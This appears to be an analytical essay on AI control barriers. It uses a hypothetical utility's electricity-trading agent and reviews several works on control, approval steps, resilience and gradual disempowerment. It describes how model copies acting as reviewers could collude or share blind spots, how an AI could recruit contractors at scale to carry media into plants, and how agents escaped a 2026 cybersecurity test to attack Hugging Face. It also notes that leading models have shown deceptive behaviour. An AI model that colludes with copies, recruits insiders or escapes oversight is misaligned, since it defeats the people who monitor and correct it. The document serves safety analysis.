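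Suppose the utility adds a second AI agent in its control room to confirm switching orders, a copy of the model that trades electricity. The two have separate accounts and share no files, so an auditor would find the barrier in place, but it could be weaker than one between two people. A human operator might refuse a suspicious order because she could lose her job over it. Two people who want to collude also have to sound each other out first, and either may report the other. Two copies with the same unintended aim might not need that conversation. They could also share a blind spot and approve a dangerous order without intending to cooperate. Beta in the common-cause calculation could therefore be close to one, in which case the second check would add almost nothing.

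The Hugging Face attack is some evidence about how copies behave. OpenAI said two of its models were responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), so many of the roughly 1,200 agents must have been copies. About 500 did not join the attack, so agents running on the same model do not always act alike. However, an agent that stays out of an attack hasn't necessarily tried to stop it. All of these agents were taking the test, and none was assigned to check another's work, so the case is weak evidence about how a copy would behave as a reviewer.

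Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are optimistic about controlling AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). But even they warn that when many applications rely on the same model, an attacker can exploit one flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

The utility could put a different model in the control room, though models trained on similar data may share some faults. A person would be more independent, as would a simple mechanical interlock that prevents two switches from closing together.

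### Paying or persuading people to cross

An AI system that cannot carry a USB stick into a plant could ask somebody else to do it. Intelligence services already work this way, and the Dutch reportedly recruited the man who brought Stuxnet into Natanz. AI might increase the number of people a recruiter can approach. Suppose one contractor in 500 would plug in an unknown drive for money. A recruiter who approaches ten contractors has about a 2% chance of finding one, while software that approaches 1,000 has about an 86% chance. But if one contractor in 50 reports the offer, the same 1,000 approaches will also produce about 20 reports, so recruiting on that scale works only if nobody collects the reports or acts on them.

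To pay people, the system also needs money it can spend without its owner noticing. Investigators of the 2026 incidents have not reported any agent obtaining such money. Fear of punishment also still protects the barrier, because courts can imprison the contractors an agent needs, even though they can't imprison the agent.

Persuading people costs less than bribing them, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticised experiments that asked for small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, because these reveal little about whether AI could talk somebody into a dangerous act.

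However, many routes across a barrier require no such sacrifice. A control-room employee may see emailing next week's repair schedule to a colleague as a routine favour. The trading agent could then get what it needed even if the prediction were correct. The software maintainer in AISI's tests did refuse an agent's malicious code, but that is a single case, and maintainers know to be suspicious of such requests.

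### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. In their account, people lose control in two steps. More capable systems gain more power, and powerful systems then act against human interests. Researchers who expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, often doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving the systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

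Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker stops the system automatically when it passes a safety limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. The trading agent might have an account that can only submit bids, a cap on its losses and a delay during which staff can cancel an order. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the company to lose business to a less careful competitor.

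They also argue that AI will have to work reliably in less important decisions before it gets access to important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible, its makers would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. This process would remove many crude failures, but it would be less effective against a system that behaved well until it had more access. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with AI, though they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

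The utility's trading agent could also gain wider access to the grid by earning trust. A good bidding record is evidence that the agent can bid well, but it isn't evidence of what the agent would do with control of a power station.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to favour careful companies. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo's cautious approach succeeded while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media went differently, partly because harm is much harder to trace to a particular product. A delayed repair that happened to help the trading agent would be closer to the social media case, because nobody would see a crash and the manager who delayed the repair would probably have a plausible reason.

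AI systems also lack bodies and legal standing. A model could not have turned the key on the Saudi safety controllers or stood beside the motor in Booz Allen's laboratory to start it. These physical limits are useful because a password cannot get around them, although a person or a robot could. The lack of legal standing is a weaker barrier. An AI agent generally cannot own a bank account or hold a licence in its own name, but the trading agent does not need to because it trades in the utility's name.

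According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached the internet but did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems. Their parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, stayed on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still switch the agents off.

### Defenders with AI, and resilience

Defenders can use AI to search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. Narayanan and Kapoor think this often favours the defender, who can examine a system from the inside. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale that unaided people could not match. Attackers could download many of these tools too, yet the tools became a standard part of defence.

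The comparison works better for a web browser than for a power station. A browser company can find a flaw and send every user a fix within a week. A power station may have to wait for a shutdown to change a controller, and some old controllers cannot check who is sending a command. AI can find that weakness quickly, but someone still has to buy and install new equipment to fix it.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They expect AI to upset the balance between attack and defence at first, and they list power grids, hospitals and small government agencies among the places at real risk. Their original essay argued that AI affects the economy only as quickly as organisations can change their procedures, but they note that attackers can use a new tool without waiting for such changes.

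Their main remedy is resilience, which they describe as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. It includes making attacks less likely to succeed and limiting the damage when they do. For a power grid, that could mean paying experts to look for flaws, sharing warnings quickly and keeping crews who can work the breakers by hand. The earlier cases support this approach, since manual work and spare equipment limited the damage more often than the barrier itself did.

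The follow-up is about people who misuse AI, but the 2025 essay argues that the same defences would also help against misaligned systems. This is plausible for restoring power to a grid, because the repair is the same whether a person or an AI opened the breakers. But recovery may not end the problem. In 2015 the Ukrainian crews closed the breakers and the attackers did not come back that day, whereas a misaligned system that still had access might open them again.

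Resilience also requires many organisations to act together. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the US government's record on this as underwhelming and blame its slow procedures. They still prefer resilience to limiting who can have powerful models, because the best freely downloadable models are only months behind the most advanced ones. Such limits would therefore delay wider access only briefly, and a single cheaper training method could make them ineffective.

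### A simulation of mandatory approval

If AI can do everything faster except wait for permission, compulsory waiting might be an especially good barrier. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, examines this with a simulation. The paper gives narrow meanings to three familiar words:

- Intelligence is skill at choosing what to test. If two systems have the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent one proposes more hypotheses that turn out to be right.
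- Knowledge is the relevant information a system can reach without running new experiments or gaining new permissions.
- Control is the set of actions a system can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access.

Luuk scores each from 0 to 1 and combines them into a measure of what the system can achieve:

competence = IKC + KC + C

The first term covers new discoveries the system uses, the second covers known procedures, and the third covers power that requires no understanding, such as a dictator's. A system with intelligence and knowledge of 0.5 each and control of 0.2 scores 0.35 (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2). Doubling its intelligence raises the score to 0.40, while doubling its control raises it to 0.70. Control matters most here because Luuk put it in every term, so the formula expresses the paper's view and is not evidence for it. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device,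 not a calibrated law.

The simulated agent looks for useful discoveries among 100 possibilities, some of which it can test only after making others. In the digital scenario it starts with ten of them, and nine useless ideas accompany every real possibility. With probability *b*, the agent tests the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share *r* of the available ideas is useful, its chance of choosing a useful one is:

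b + (1 − b)r

Luuk sets *b* at 0.9 for a highly intelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. When almost every idea is useless, the highly intelligent agent is up to nine times as fast. If half the ideas were useful, it would be only about 1.7 times as fast (0.95 ÷ 0.55), because picking at random would work well too.

Luuk then required authorisation for ten steps on which many later discoveries depend, so each of these steps took 20 times as long to test. The table shows the average time each agent needed to make all the gains it could, measured in multiples of the time one ordinary test takes.

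| Digital scenario | Ordinary agent | Highly intelligent agent | Advantage of the intelligent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Ten steps need authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |

Luuk concludes that authorisation slows the highly intelligent agent disproportionately. This is right in relative terms, since that agent's time rose almost fivefold while the ordinary agent's rose by about 60%. But authorisation added more units of time to the ordinary agent, about 56 compared with 41. The ratio between the two agents' times fell because a long wait lengthens a short job by a larger proportion. For example, a 100-hour intrusion takes 100 times as long as a one-hour one, but if both have to wait a day for approval, they take 124 and 25 hours, a ratio of about five.

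The wait would still give staff a day to notice even the fastest intruder. But even when it needed authorisation, the intelligent agent finished in 51.5 units, well ahead of the ordinary agent that didn't need it. In this comparison, lowering intelligence delayed the agent more than requiring authorisation did. Luuk acknowledges that lower intelligence causes long delays in every scenario, but argues that if a running system were improving itself quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time. If it improved slowly, there would also be time for limits on control to work. Developers would also resist making systems less intelligent, because that would make them less useful.

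In the physical research scenario, each test took 100 times as long, and the highly intelligent agent needed 979 units even when it needed no authorisation. Its advantage fell from 8.9 to 5.5 times when Luuk added authorisation. These results support the optimists' point that experiments take time, provided intelligence does not shorten them. Luuk assumes it does not, but admits that better instruments could make later tests much faster.

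Two other assumptions in the simulation matter for real barriers. The agent cannot get round an authorisation step, which may make authorisation look stronger than it is, because many attackers in the earlier cases got round one with a stolen password or by another route. The approver also never refuses or calls security, which makes authorisation look weaker because it leaves out much of what makes approval useful.

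The simulation can therefore show what follows if a delay is unavoidable, but not whether the delay at a particular plant is unavoidable. Luuk says that the simulation is not an empirical model of deployed AI and asks researchers to test approval steps on real agents. The paper recommends physical keys and approval by several people for critical actions, so that deceiving one employee isn't enough. It also acknowledges that purely digital actions often lack such steps, as when software moves money or reconfigures cloud computers within seconds.

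### Spread between the economy, culture and the state

An approval step can stop an action, but people might also lose influence without anyone taking a forbidden action. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people's work. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, people could lose their influence even if no AI system is trying to gain power.

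The paper states that we should not expect this loss to stay confined to one of the three systems, and gives three reasons:

- The links between the systems do not favour human interests. A state can regulate companies, but companies can also lobby the state, as tobacco firms did for decades while their advertising shaped public attitudes.
- Using one system to correct another can move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people no longer depend on employers, but they do depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.
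- Similar incentives apply in every system. Companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors, states adopt it to keep up with rivals, and people may choose AI companions because they enjoy them.

Banking history supports the point about lobbying, since banks used money earned in one business to seek permission to enter others. Seeking permission can take decades and sometimes fails, as it did when Walmart tried to open a bank.

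The argument about dependence on the state raises a different problem, because the state also maintains many of the barriers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. A law separating AI companies from banks would be little help to citizens if the government enforcing it no longer answered to them.

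Even perfect barriers between the economy, culture and the state would not help if shared incentives led each of them to replace people independently, because nothing would need to spread from one to another. This resembles the case in which separate AI systems take over the areas where they already work.

The examples show that influence can pass from one system to another, but not how often or how far. Nobody has observed an economy that could do without most human work, so the evidence for the final outcome consists of analogies and reasoning about incentives.

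### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse, such as wealth buying political influence that brings more wealth. Jedlička argues that neither takes enough account of feedback that slows the process down.

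Jedlička describes several sources of such feedback. People act on what they believe about AI, true or not, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. They also organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Europe's labour protections or China's control over companies could also lead to different outcomes from those in the United States.

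The paper's title refers to a point when society changes abruptly because people expect very advanced AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. If enough people acted on that expectation, they might stop the technology from being built.

This weakens the claim that the same incentives will produce the same result everywhere. It also makes the links between systems look more hopeful, because a popular movement can use culture to change the law just as a company can. But Jedlička does not answer the three reasons one by one, and one example fits the opposing case. Jedlička suggests that Europe's social security might absorb job losses better, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about that solution because it makes people depend on the state.

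Resistance also has to succeed, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests against AI are too small to stop its spread. The gradual scenarios could play out for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict and suppress a revolt. Social conflict might not give people more control either, since a government frightened by riots might buy more surveillance.

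### Disputes over fact and over capability

Some of these disagreements are factual and could be checked, such as whether the 2026 incidents happened because the agents were capable or because the barriers were poor. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the Hugging Face attack entirely. Researchers could test this by running similar agents in a well-built, monitored environment. AISI's Zero Energy range came closer to that than most tests, but nobody responded to its alerts.

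Another factual dispute is whether competition will favor human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that don't. Both could be right at different times, if oversight is profitable while AI is unreliable but not once AI improves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision, which would help show which prediction is more accurate.

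Writers also disagree because they imagine different AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, and they do not try to predict what comes after the world they describe. Kulveit and colleagues assume systems that can replace people in nearly all mental work but need not scheme against anyone. Luuk assumes an agent that has near-perfect judgement about what to test but must wait at approval steps.

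Evidence from present barriers is most useful for systems close to present ones. Luuk considers whether every complex system might have a flaw leading to critical controls that a superintelligent agent would find. If so, Luuk writes, limits on control would ultimately be futile, and the agent's good aims would be the only protection left. Luuk doubts this, because the agent would still need the information and access to exploit the flaw before anyone reacted. No test of today's agents can settle whether a much more capable one could do that.

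The assumed level of capability also affects what governments should do now. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage models that anyone can download, so that small utilities and hospitals can afford AI for their own defence. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. A government that changed course late could stop new releases but not recall models people had already downloaded.
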